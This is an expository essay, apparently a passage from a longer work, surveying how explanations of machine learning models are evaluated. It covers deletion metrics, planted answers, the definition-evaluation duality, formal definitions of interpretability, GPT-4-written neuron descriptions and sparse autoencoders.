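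Deletion scores can also conflict with people's idea of good evidence. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that an explanation similar to the words people marked may not score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. We would expect this from Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, because the people were explaining the right answer, while the scores depend on what the model does.

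### Planting the answer

Researchers can build a known answer into a model. Tomsett and colleagues tried this with computer-generated pictures, but it worked only for very simple networks, and the results did not resemble those from more complex ones. Zhou and Shah altered the training data instead. They gave film reviews random labels, so nothing in the original text could predict them. Then they added a word to each review that matched its label, such as "terrible" for one label and "excellent" for the other. A model can do well on these reviews only by using the added word, so a faithful explanation has to rank that word first.

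LIME put the added words at the top of its ranking practically every time. Plain gradients did so 91 percent of the time, but only 51 percent when the researchers added words to reviews with one of the two labels and left the others alone. The task became harder when they added a whole sentence, such as "Not worth the money!" LIME put an average of 72 percent of the sentence's words at the top, compared with 25 percent for a random ranking. When the researchers swapped common words such as "a" and "the" throughout the review to match the label, no method found more than 65 percent of the swapped words.

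The methods may be better than these lower figures suggest. A model needs only one telltale word from an added sentence to predict the label, so an explanation that leaves out the rest of the sentence could be correct. Planted answers are most trustworthy when the model has only one clue to use, which is also the easiest case to explain. Zhou and Shah also note that researchers can plant only certain kinds of reasoning. Still, these models are the closest thing this research has to the fixed points of thermometry, because researchers know at least roughly where the right answer lies.

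### The definition-evaluation duality

Usually, someone invents an explanation method, scores it on a metric and reports that it beats older methods. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts the metric would take this detour. They could simply search for the explanation with the highest score. A metric $m$ therefore defines a best explanation of the input $x$,

$$e^*(x) = \arg\max_e\, m(x, e),$$

which means the explanation $e$ for which $m(x,e)$ is largest. The reverse is also true. Any explanation method $d$ defines a metric,

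$$m_d(x, e) = -\lVert e - d(x) \rVert,$$

which scores every explanation by how close it is to the one that $d$ produces. The method $d$ always wins on this metric. Zhou and Shah call this relationship the definition-evaluation duality.

Researchers were already using metrics whose design guaranteed one method the top score. The simple deletion method of feature attribution scores a perfect 1.000 on a metric that checks whether a ranking of words matches the effects of deleting each one, because the method and the metric use the same calculation.

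Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to optimise, because even a 19-word sentence, the average length in Zhou and Shah's experiment, has about 120 million billion possible rankings. They used beam search, which builds up a ranking one word at a time. It tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising beginnings, tries every remaining word in second place, and so on. They applied this to a model that classifies sentences from film reviews:

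| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference | Words of planted sentences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 67% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 72% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 61% |
| Plain gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 70% |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 25% |

The search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, and was slightly faster. The last column comes from the separate experiment with planted sentences, in which each label had its own sentences. Plain gradients did badly on the deletion scores but found more of the planted words than direct search did.

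### Whether optimising is gaming

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this by testing their explanations on four other metrics, and found few. The search did best on one, where deleting 25.2 percent of the words was enough to change the model's answer, compared with 28.1 percent for LIME. It was competitive on two more. On the fourth, a random ranking beat every real method, which they reasonably take as a fault in the metric.

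They also worried that the search might exploit quirks in how the model responds to particular fragments. If it did, small changes to the ranking should ruin its score. They tested this by shuffling the rankings by various amounts. The search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods on some metrics, but it still beat them on the scores it had optimised.

This is good evidence that the search did not produce nonsense, but weaker evidence that a higher score means a truer explanation, because the four other metrics also work by deleting words and could share the same faults. The six experiments with planted answers don't have this weakness. Despite its clear lead on the deletion scores, direct search found a larger share of the planted words than LIME in only one of them, the same share in three and a smaller share in two.

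Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that someone who controls the model can easily game faithfulness scores. They wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detects whether the input is a whole review, only the words in an explanation, or a review with those words deleted. The program passes whole reviews to the original classifier. It outputs complete confidence in the original answer when given only the explanation's words, and zero confidence in that answer when given the leftover words.

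The classifier's predictions on whole reviews stayed the same, and so did the explanations. But for one explanation method, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even for randomly chosen words, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 with the original classifier. The detector's accuracy on film reviews was only 85 to 94 percent.

Hsia's team also gamed a metric designed to avoid unnatural inputs. The metric uses a separate scoring model, trained on texts with random words hidden, and is supposed to detect explanations that merely encode the answer. For each review, the researchers took the classifier's predicted label and picked the ten words most typical of that label in the training data, using nothing else from the classifier. The scoring model classed these explanations as genuine.

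The two studies are compatible, because Zhou and Shah searched for explanations of a fixed model and Hsia's team changed the model. An auditor examining someone else's model should worry more about the wrapper, since the developer could have tuned the model's response to fragments. Hsia and colleagues don't object to optimisation as such. They think a good benchmark for explanations should work like a famous collection of photographs on which researchers could lower the error rate only by making real advances in computer vision.

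### Whether evaluation is circular

If researchers use the same metric to define the best explanation and to evaluate it, the evaluation is circular. A high score then shows only that the search found an explanation that scores well. They need a separate reason to trust the metric before concluding that the explanation is faithful, and the random rectangle casts doubt on the metric.

Some evaluations avoid this circularity. The list of correct answers would score best on predictive accuracy, but a model has no access to that list during the test. Zhou and Shah make the same point about planted answers. An explanation method has access to the model and the input, but not to the record of which words the researchers added. The duality still holds, since a best explanation exists, but no search can find it by calculating the score. Deletion scores are vulnerable because a method can calculate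 them.

Adding more metrics does not solve the problem, because developers can combine them into a single metric and search for the explanation that maximises it, an option Zhou and Shah mention. A measure kept out of the search does help. The planted answers served this purpose in Zhou and Shah's experiments, and without them the lead over LIME would have looked like a clear improvement. Zhou and Shah would go further and judge explanations by their practical usefulness.

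The duality also shows that choosing a metric partly defines faithfulness. In the four-word review, "superb" matters a great deal if we ask whether it is enough for the model's answer, and very little if we ask whether it is needed. Researchers could overlook this difference when they only called a word "important", but not when they calculated both scores, so in this case the measures made the concept more precise.

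### Necessity and sufficiency inside the network

Researchers now ask the same two questions about a network's internal components, such as neurons. Between 2016 and 2019, many trained small classifiers to read facts, such as sentence length, from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues urge caution in interpreting these classifiers' success, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. Researchers have to interfere with a component to find out whether it affects the output.

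Let $b$ be a measure of how strongly a network shows some behaviour, chosen so that it is 0 when all the relevant components are switched off. For a network $M$ and a set of components $C$, the simplest scores are

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{b(M) - b(M \text{ without } C)}{b(M)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{b(C \text{ alone})}{b(M)}.$$

Necessity and sufficiency for model components correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency for words, except that higher is now better for both. Suppose a language model correctly completes "Mary and John were at the shop, and John handed the bag to" with "Mary", which it scores 4.0 higher than "John". If researchers switch off component A, this gap falls only to 3.6, so A's necessity is 0.10. If they switch off everything except A, the gap is 3.2, so A's sufficiency is 0.80. Component B can do the same job as A, and switching off both reduces the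 gap to 0.4. The pair's necessity is therefore 0.90, even though A's alone is only 0.10.

Real networks behave like this. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences of this kind. When they switched off the components that mainly supplied the name, other components largely compensated. A low necessity score may therefore mean only that the network has a backup for the part removed.

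Researchers can switch off a component by setting its activation to zero, using its average value, or copying in its activation from a different sentence. Any of these may put the network into a state that no ordinary sentence would produce, which is a new form of the problem of unnatural inputs. They can also give different scores, just as average and random colours did for Tomsett and colleagues. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose judging claims about internal mechanisms along five dimensions, but still list evaluation among the open problems.

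Even a reliable necessity score would not show whether researchers have described a neuron correctly. By switching off a neuron, they might find that a network needs it to complete sentences about the sky, but wrongly describe it as a neuron for the colour blue when it responds to weather. To test the description, they have to compare it with the inputs that activate the neuron.

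## Attempts to settle the definition, 2017 to 2025

Deleting words or switching off neurons can help show whether an explanation is accurate, but not whether anyone learns from it. While some researchers worked on those tests, others tried to define interpretability, or a good explanation, precisely enough to derive a metric from the definition. Five of these definitions make sense on simple examples, but each gives at least one result that is hard to accept.

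### What the reader gains

In 2017, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, defined interpretability relative to a "target model", which can be a person, a linear formula or anything else that performs a task. A procedure gives the target some information, and the target tries the task again. If $e$ is the target's error rate before and $e'$ its error rate afterwards, the procedure is $\delta$-interpretable when

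$$e' \leq \delta \cdot e,$$

so a smaller $\delta$ is better. In one example, a semiconductor engineer read a short list of rules learned from factory data, spotted a problem with gas flows, and raised the share of good wafers from 80 to 81 percent. Errors fell from 20 to 19 percent, which makes $\delta$ 0.95.

A longer version of the paper, *TIP* (2017), compares the procedure to testing a pupil before and after a lesson. If $\delta$ is above 1, the lesson made the pupil worse. The paper also applies the definition to an earlier study in which 47 students used rules to diagnose patients. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The students were right 97 percent of the time with one format of rules and 82 percent with another, so $\delta$ was 0.06 and 0.36. In the refused-loan example, where customers who get no reply mispredict 40 percent of decisions, the short reply has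 a $\delta$ of 0.55, the complete formula 0.85 and the false paragraph about 1.2.

These scores are sensible because the customers' task was to predict the bank's model. But the definition allows any task, and the procedure doesn't need access to the model. If the customers' task were to predict which borrowers will default, a good leaflet on household budgets might help them a great deal and get an excellent $\delta$, though it contains nothing about the bank's model. Dhurandhar and colleagues also give a narrower definition, which requires the information to come from the model but not to describe accurately how the model works.

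The target must also stay the same kind of model, so a linear formula, for example, can receive only information that a linear formula can use. In one of their examples, which fits this rule only loosely, a procedure added 19 variables to a linear formula for predicting medical costs, cutting its average error from 103.64 to 95.83 percent of the average cost. They concede that this makes the formula more complex in the technical sense, but argue that experts would still find it interpretable. The definition therefore still depends on experts' judgment of what is interpretable, which a definition should replace.

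Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, also compare the reader before and after an explanation, but try to measure understanding itself. They combine four views of what understanding is: feeling that you understand, having a concise description, being able to use it, and connecting it with other things you know. For a reader $X$ and a subject $p$,

$$\kappa(X,p) = \hat{\kappa} \cdot c \cdot \phi \cdot \Upsilon \cdot \frac{I}{K}.$$

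Here $\hat{\kappa}$ is 1 if the reader claims to understand and 0 if not, $c$ is how concisely the reader stores the information, $\phi$ is how well it connects with their other knowledge, and $\Upsilon$ is how well they do on tasks that require it. The fraction $I/K$ is how much of the total information about the subject the reader has. An explanation's effectiveness is $\kappa$ after the reader sees it minus $\kappa$ before.

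Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because $K$ is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of the subject, and no general method can find that length. Cope and McBurney acknowledge the problem and ask for computable substitutes.

Multiplying the factors has the clear advantage of giving a score of zero to a confident reader who knows nothing, but it also gives zero to a knowledgeable reader who denies understanding. Suppose a reader's other four factors are 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which multiply to about 0.17. If the reader says they don't understand, their score is 0. Encouragement that only raised this self-rating from 0 to 1 would then count as an explanation with an effectiveness of 0.17. Since ratings did not predict helpfulness in Hase and Bansal's study, it is hard to justify letting the reader's opinion alone reduce the score to zero.

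### What the explanation contains

Other definitions score the explanation or the model directly, without testing readers. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) start from research in psychology and philosophy, where researchers usually assume that an explanation is true and ask what else makes it good. Two common answers are that it should be simple and that it should apply to many cases. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose measures of simplicity and breadth alongside fidelity.

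Some of their measures apply to the features an explanation uses, such as exact ages or age groups. These measures use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let $X$ be the original input, $Z$ its version in the explanation, and $Y$ the model's output. If $I(X;Z)$ is low, many different inputs look the same in the explanation, which makes it simple and broad. Their measure of fidelity is $I(Z;Y)$, which is high when the features still contain what is needed to work out the model's output.

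They tried this on a decision tree that identifies which of twelve scribes copied a page of a medieval Bible. The tree's rules were known, so they could check the explanations that LIME produced from three sets of features:

| Features | $I(X;Z)$ | $I(Z;Y)$ | LIME's reported fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 8.80 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Three values overwritten at random | 3.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
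| Values grouped into ranges | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The randomly damaged features scored best on fidelity and on LIME's own measure of fit. But in the case Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez examined, the damage had erased an important feature, and LIME's explanation was wrong about which features counted for and against the tree's answer. The grouped values had the lowest fidelity score but gave an explanation closer to the tree's real rules. Overwriting values can't add information about the output, so the difference between 0.51 and 0.49 is presumably estimation error. Even a perfect estimate would be an average over many pages and could hide a bad explanation of one page. They intend their metrics to help people choose a method for a particular task and decide which explanations to test on readers, but not to replace those tests.

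Their measure of breadth for feature attributions is more convincing. They call it effective complexity, and it is the smallest number of top-ranked features that have to stay fixed for the prediction to hold when everything else varies:

$$k^* = \min\{k : \mathbb{E}[\text{loss with only the top } k \text{ features fixed}] < \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error someone is willing to tolerate. For one news article, integrated gradients needed 6 words and plain gradients needed 17. When the researchers replaced all the other words at random, the classifier kept its answer about three quarters of the time in both cases. The shorter list was therefore about as good, at least for that article.

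Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, score how hard a procedure is to learn. They break it into steps that the reader already knows how to do, and count what the reader has to keep in mind at each one:

$$\text{cognitive complexity} = \sum_{n} e^{\,1 + P(n) + C(n)},$$

where $P(n)$ is the number of earlier steps that feed directly into step $n$, and $C(n)$ is the number of conditions that apply to it. A higher score means a less interpretable procedure. To calculate a shop's revenue, most people would multiply each price by the quantity sold and then add up the results, which is two steps. Someone who has studied vectors knows this as a single operation, the dot product.

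| Task | Reader who knows the dot product | Reader who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all items | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| Only items costing more than $10 | 7.4 | 27.5 |
| Only items costing more than $10 that sold more than 100 | 20.1 | 74.7 |

The score accounts for what readers know, and it roughly fits Lage and colleagues' finding that an unfamiliar concept slows people down more than an extra line. However, repeating a step adds nothing to the score, because Lalor and Guo assume that people immediately understand an instruction to do something for every item. The weighted sum in the bank's loan model would therefore score 2.7 for a statistician whether it had forty inputs or forty thousand.

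The problem is even clearer with neural networks, because a trained network and one with random weights follow the same procedure with different numbers and so would get the same score. A person can learn exactly how a network calculates its output and still not know why it rejects a particular loan application.

The exponential is also a guess. One step with four things to keep in mind counts for more than seven steps with two each (54.6 against 51.7), and Lalor and Guo ran no experiment on people that could support this. They did score two recommendation systems. The one people usually consider simpler scored 172, and the other 259 or 360, depending on the reader's expertise. They suggest that regulators could set a maximum score for loan algorithms, but a lender could meet such a limit with an enormous linear model.

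Sovrano and Vitali (2023), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, rate a text by how well it answers relevant questions. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who held that to explain something is to answer a question with the intention of making someone understand. They list the aspects of a subject that need explaining, such as "heart" and "angina", and combine each with basic question words such as "why", "how" and "what". A language model then rates how relevant each piece of the text is to each question, from 0 to 1. The average degree of explainability is

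$$\text{DoX} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,|A|}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{d} p(d, q_a),$$

where $Q$ is the set of question words, $A$ is the set of aspects, and $p(d, q_a)$ is the relevance of a piece of text $d$ to question $q$ about aspect $a$. The last sum leaves out pieces whose relevance is below a threshold. A sentence saying that angina happens when part of the heart lacks oxygen scores 0.29 for a list of aspects of heart disease. It does well on "why" and "how" but gets nothing for "who" and "when".

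DoX adds up every relevant piece of text and has no maximum, so it is not the share of questions answered. One loan system's score rose from 0.50 to 7.45 when the researchers added 58 web pages to its explanations. For a heart-disease system, a static document of more than fifty pages got the same score as an interactive guide to the same material. DoX also assumes the text is true, so the bank's false paragraph could score well. Sovrano and Vitali say people should always use DoX with a measure of correctness.

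They conclude from experiments with more than 190 people that DoX measures explainability, but the evidence is weak. Readers with the extra web pages did better in a quiz, but this comparison covered only questions that the original explanations couldn't answer. Across systems, the correlation between DoX and quiz scores was 0.62, far from statistically significant (p = 0.38). These figures imply that there were only about four data points.

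The metric is easier to defend when the aim is to check how much relevant information a text contains. *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (2023) uses it this way on documentation from online platforms in the European Union.

### Twelve properties in place of one definition

If no single formula captures a good explanation, researchers can list the qualities they want and measure each one. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collected twelve from earlier work:

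| Concerns | Property | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is true of the model |
| Content | Completeness | It covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible |
| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | It shows why the model gave this output and not another |
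| Content | Covariate complexity | It uses concepts that people understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation are clear |
| Presentation | Confidence | It includes accurate information about uncertainty |
| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| User | Coherence | It fits what people already know and believe |
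| User | Controllability | The user can interact with it or correct it |

The list separates correctness, which Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, from coherence, which is close to their plausibility. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is correct but scores low on coherence, because people expect it to highlight the animal.

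To see how researchers had been evaluating explanations, they then searched twelve major conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only examples that looked convincing. About 58 percent included a quantitative evaluation, and 22 percent tested the method on people. Fewer than a quarter of the papers with such tests, or about 5 percent of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

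Most papers with quantitative results measured only one or two of the twelve properties. Seventy-three measured exactly one, often coherence, which is how well explanations match people's expectations. A method can score well on coherence without describing the model correctly. Practice improved over the period, as fewer papers relied on examples alone, but the share that included tests on people stayed at around 20 percent.

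Researchers still use the list. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on explaining models that classify time series, measures several of the properties, including correctness, completeness and continuity. It assesses coherence by checking whether different explanation methods agree. This is convenient, but methods can agree because they share a fault.

Some of the properties conflict. Nauta and colleagues suggest that completeness and compactness may be "diametrical opposites", since each input the bank adds makes its reply more complete but longer. How much they conflict depends on the model and the reader. If two of the forty inputs determined nearly every decision, a short reply could be almost complete. A statistician also needs fewer words than most readers to understand the same formula.

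Correctness and coherence, by contrast, conflict because the model doesn't reason as people expect. In the husky example, a developer could remove the conflict by training a better classifier, but no amount of training would make a complete account of a complicated model short.

### Combining the properties into one number

Nauta and colleagues recommend showing the properties side by side, for example in a radar chart, so that people can make an informed trade-off. This keeps the trade-off visible, but the bank still has to decide which reply to send. A weighted average would produce a decision, but it has more fundamental problems than how to choose the weights.

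One problem is that the properties have no common unit, so someone has to rescale them. When the bank scaled each of its four measures from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best, the false paragraph scored 0.47 and the complete formula 0.39. Adding a fourth reply of 3,000 words, which is no better than the others on any measure and which the bank would never send, would reverse that order. The complete formula would no longer look long by comparison, so its score would rise to 0.61, while the false paragraph's would rise only to 0.50.

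Equal weights also favor some groups of properties over others. Six of the twelve properties concern content, so content gets half of the total, and splitting one property into two would change that share. The properties also overlap. According to Nauta and colleagues, a test that deletes features one after another can give evidence about correctness, completeness and compactness, so an average could count the same result three times. Sovrano and Vitali weight all their question words equally and call this an objective solution, although they acknowledge that people seem to care most about "why".

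Averaging the scores also lets a false explanation compensate for being false by being short and pleasant. Multiplying them would prevent this, but then a single zero makes the whole score zero, as it does for Cope and McBurney's modest reader. It seems better to set minimum standards for properties that nothing else can replace, and to compare only the explanations that meet them. If the bank required 80 percent agreement with the model, it would reject the false paragraph however much customers liked it.

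Without the satisfaction ratings, the short reply beats the false paragraph on length, agreement and prediction, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. Choosing between the short reply and the complete formula requires a judgement, because the short reply is easier to use but less accurate.

The people who have to use the explanation, or an institution that represents them, should choose the weights, because the weights reflect what the explanation is for. A regulator could set them for the notices a bank sends to refused applicants, since the bank has a reason to value satisfied customers over well-informed ones. The developer of an explanation method is the worst person to set them, especially after seeing the scores.

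### What a metric would have to capture

These failures suggest that a score has to specify the model, the reader and the task. The reader should do the task better with the explanation than without it, including on cases the explanation didn't mention, and the improvement should come from information about that particular model. Researchers could check this by giving a second group an equally long explanation of a different model. If both groups improve by the same amount, as they would with the leaflet on household budgets, the explanation has not helped anyone understand the model.

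A rule based on postcodes would still pass this check if its predictions happened to match those of a model based on income. An auditor needs to know what the model uses, so a metric for auditors must include a separate test of accuracy, such as changing the postcode and seeing whether the decision changes. The metric must also record the reader's effort, since almost anyone can predict a linear model's output with its full formula and enough time. The result would be a short set of numbers for each reader and task. It need not include the reader's satisfaction, though a company might want to measure that for other reasons.

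### Whether researchers need an agreed concept

Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues argued in a 2019 survey of explainable AI that researchers should agree on the concept before building metrics on it. Without this agreement, two teams can report unrelated scores for "explainability". They defined an explainable system as one that gives details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a particular audience. Including the audience is an improvement, but the definition doesn't help the bank choose a reply, because "clear" and "easy to understand" still need a measure. The rival view is Chang's epistemic iteration, in which researchers begin with rough measures and correct the concept as they go.

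In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan doubted that anyone needs the concept. She argued that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical definition captures it. She also argued that people want interpretability for other purposes, such as justifying decisions and preventing discrimination, which they can often achieve in other ways. A bank, for example, could look for discrimination by comparing how often it refuses applicants from different neighbourhoods, without explaining the model.

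Krishnan's argument is a good reason not to treat interpretability as valuable in itself, and to measure the real goal where possible. It works less well for problems nobody anticipated, which were Doshi-Velez and Kim's main reason for wanting explanations. But Krishnan could reply that explanations don't reliably reveal those problems either, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found with the overpriced apartment.

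Pluralists think that there are several legitimate concepts of interpretability and that the search for a single definition is a mistake. Lipton's separation of the ideas behind the word lends some support to this view, and so does the philosophy of explanation. Sovrano and Vitali compare five theories of explanation using a technical statement about why an electron in a hydrogen atom emits light. A causal realist, who thinks that explanations describe causes, would call the statement an explanation even if the listener doesn't understand it. Achinstein would do so only if the speaker intends to make the listener understand and takes account of what the listener already knows. Theories from cognitive science require the statement to correct something in the listener's picture of the world.

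A researcher who deletes words to test faithfulness is closest to the causal realist, and one who tests readers is closest to the cognitive scientist. Their scores can disagree without either being wrong. Pluralism fits the conflicting results well, but it could also excuse any bad metric, since its inventor can always claim to be measuring a different concept. Campbell and Fiske's test offers some protection against this. Under their test, a new concept is justified if different ways of measuring it agree with each other and differ from measures of existing concepts.

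In two papers from 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi tried to settle the definition for one field, the study of mechanisms inside neural networks. They define an explanation in this field as one that is about the network itself, refers to things that really exist in it, describes step by step how one thing causes the next, and makes claims that a test could refute. A faithful explanation should match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, which rules out the postcode rule.

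This definition leaves out the audience, which is central to the definition by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. The two are compatible if the first defines a correct account of a mechanism and the second defines a useful account for a reader. An account that nobody can follow could satisfy the first definition.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare explanations that meet their definition by their explanatory virtues, the qualities that philosophers of science look for in a good theory. Their list includes accuracy, simplicity, unification and being hard to vary, which means that changing a detail would spoil the explanation. The bank's false paragraph is very easy to vary, because it would sound just as good if the reason given were the applicant's time at their address instead of their time in their job.

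Virtues can conflict just as the twelve properties can, so researchers still have to decide how to weight them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, in which researchers use their understanding of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A better understanding should allow a shorter proof or a higher bound, and anyone can measure both. But a short proof may still be hard to read, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a clear definition of simplicity as an open problem.

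## Language models as explainers and judges, from 2023

Large networks have too many neurons for people to examine one by one. Even GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards, has 307,200. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a short description of each of these neurons. They also used GPT-4 to grade the descriptions, which gave researchers an interpretability score that needed no human readers and could cover a whole network.

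### Scoring a description

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has an activation for every token. Bills and colleagues ran tens of thousands of short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded the activations. They then gave GPT-4 the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly, with the activation next to each token, and asked what the neuron responds to. GPT-4's explanation might be "colour words".

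Next they gave this description to a simulator, which was GPT-4 again. The simulator saw other excerpts without the neuron's activations, and had to predict the activation for each token from the description. The score is the correlation between the real and predicted activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}},$$

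where $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the prediction, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are their averages.

In this invented example, the description is "colour words" and the excerpt has five tokens:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| sky | 4 | 0 |
| is | 0 | 0 |
| blue | 9 | 10 |
| today | 2 | 0 |

The real activations average 3 and the predictions average 2. The numerator is 60 and the denominator is about 67, so the score is 0.90. But suppose blue is the only colour the neuron responds to, and the next excerpt is "She wore a red coat". The simulator predicts 10 for "red", while the neuron stays at 0 throughout the excerpt. Over all ten tokens, the score falls to 0.54. The same description of the same neuron can look excellent or mediocre, depending on which excerpts are in the test.

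This is forward simulation, as in Hase and Bansal's experiments, except that the reader is a language model and predicts a neuron's activations instead of a classifier's answer. The score compares these predictions with the real activations, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the description. It does depend on the simulator's abilities, and two copies of GPT-4 might understand a description that means little to a person. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes, that Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people also preferred the higher-scoring descriptions.

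The notes also describe a more demanding version of the score. The researchers put the simulator's predictions into GPT-2 XL in place of the neuron's real activations, and measured how much the model's output changed:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{predicted}}}{D_{\text{average}}},$$

where $D_{\text{predicted}}$ is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities with the predictions in place, and $D_{\text{average}}$ is the change when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions that do no better than the average score 0. This costs far more to compute, so the team mostly relied on the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy.

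### What the low scores meant

Most of the scores were poor. OpenAI's short summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but that most of those neurons were "not very interesting". The average score was 0.147 in one layer that the team studied closely. Scores fell in later layers and fell sharply when the team tried to explain larger models.

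A low score could mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that it has a meaning people have no word for, or that GPT-4 failed to find it. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) examined the last possibility by changing how they presented the excerpts. The original format put a number after every token, which made the text hard to follow. When they showed the plain text followed by a list of the most activating tokens, the average score of descriptions by GPT-3.5, a weaker model, rose from 0.096 to 0.125 on randomly chosen neurons. GPT-4's descriptions averaged about 0.12 in either format, so the clearer format helped only the weaker model, and scores remained low for both.

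Lee and colleagues also used a smaller simulator to rescore neurons that had originally scored above 0.35, and GPT-4's descriptions averaged only 0.23. Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, since they had picked the neurons for their high scores. Yet five of the researchers rated GPT-4's descriptions of such neurons about 4.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters may have relied mainly on the strongest activations, which a description can match well while missing most of what the neuron does.

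Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong thing to describe, because so many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, a mix that no short phrase covers.

A low average score doesn't show how common polysemantic neurons are, though they certainly exist. The score requires one brief description per neuron, so a neuron with three clear meanings can score as badly as one with none. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts a neuron's activations into groups, describes each group separately, and revises the descriptions after checking them against the neuron. These descriptions match the activations significantly better than descriptions written in one pass. Some neurons therefore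 looked unreadable only because of the format. In late 2026, researchers measured neurons again and reopened the question.

Bills and colleagues had also searched for readable combinations of neurons. They started from a random weighted combination, had GPT-4 describe what activated it, adjusted the weights to fit the description better, and repeated the process. The resulting combinations had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons in the same layer. As Zhou and Shah's work on optimising metrics would suggest, a search for high scores will find them, and they are little evidence that the network uses the combinations. But the result did show that a layer contains patterns that are much easier to describe than its neurons.

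### Sparse autoencoders

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. This works if only a few concepts are present at a time, because they then rarely interfere with one another.

Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. In their example, a network has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally likely situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron turns on only in the first situation, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on in the first two situations, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its average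 loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these meanings. It rewrites the activations of a layer, $\mathbf{x}$, as a sum of many possible patterns, only a few of which are active at once:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a pattern of activity across the neurons, and $f_i$ is how active that pattern is, which is never below zero. Researchers call each pattern a feature. In training, the autoencoder minimises

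$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rewritten version of $\mathbf{x}$, and $\lambda$ is the price of activity.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with the patterns (1, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for Korean text and (0.71, 0.71) for web requests. The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both blue and web requests. If both neurons have an activation of 0.71, this could mean web requests at strength 1, or blue and Korean text at strength 0.71 each. Both fit exactly, but the total activity is 1 in the first case and 1.42 in the second, so the penalty favours web requests. The method relies on the simpler combination usually being the right one.

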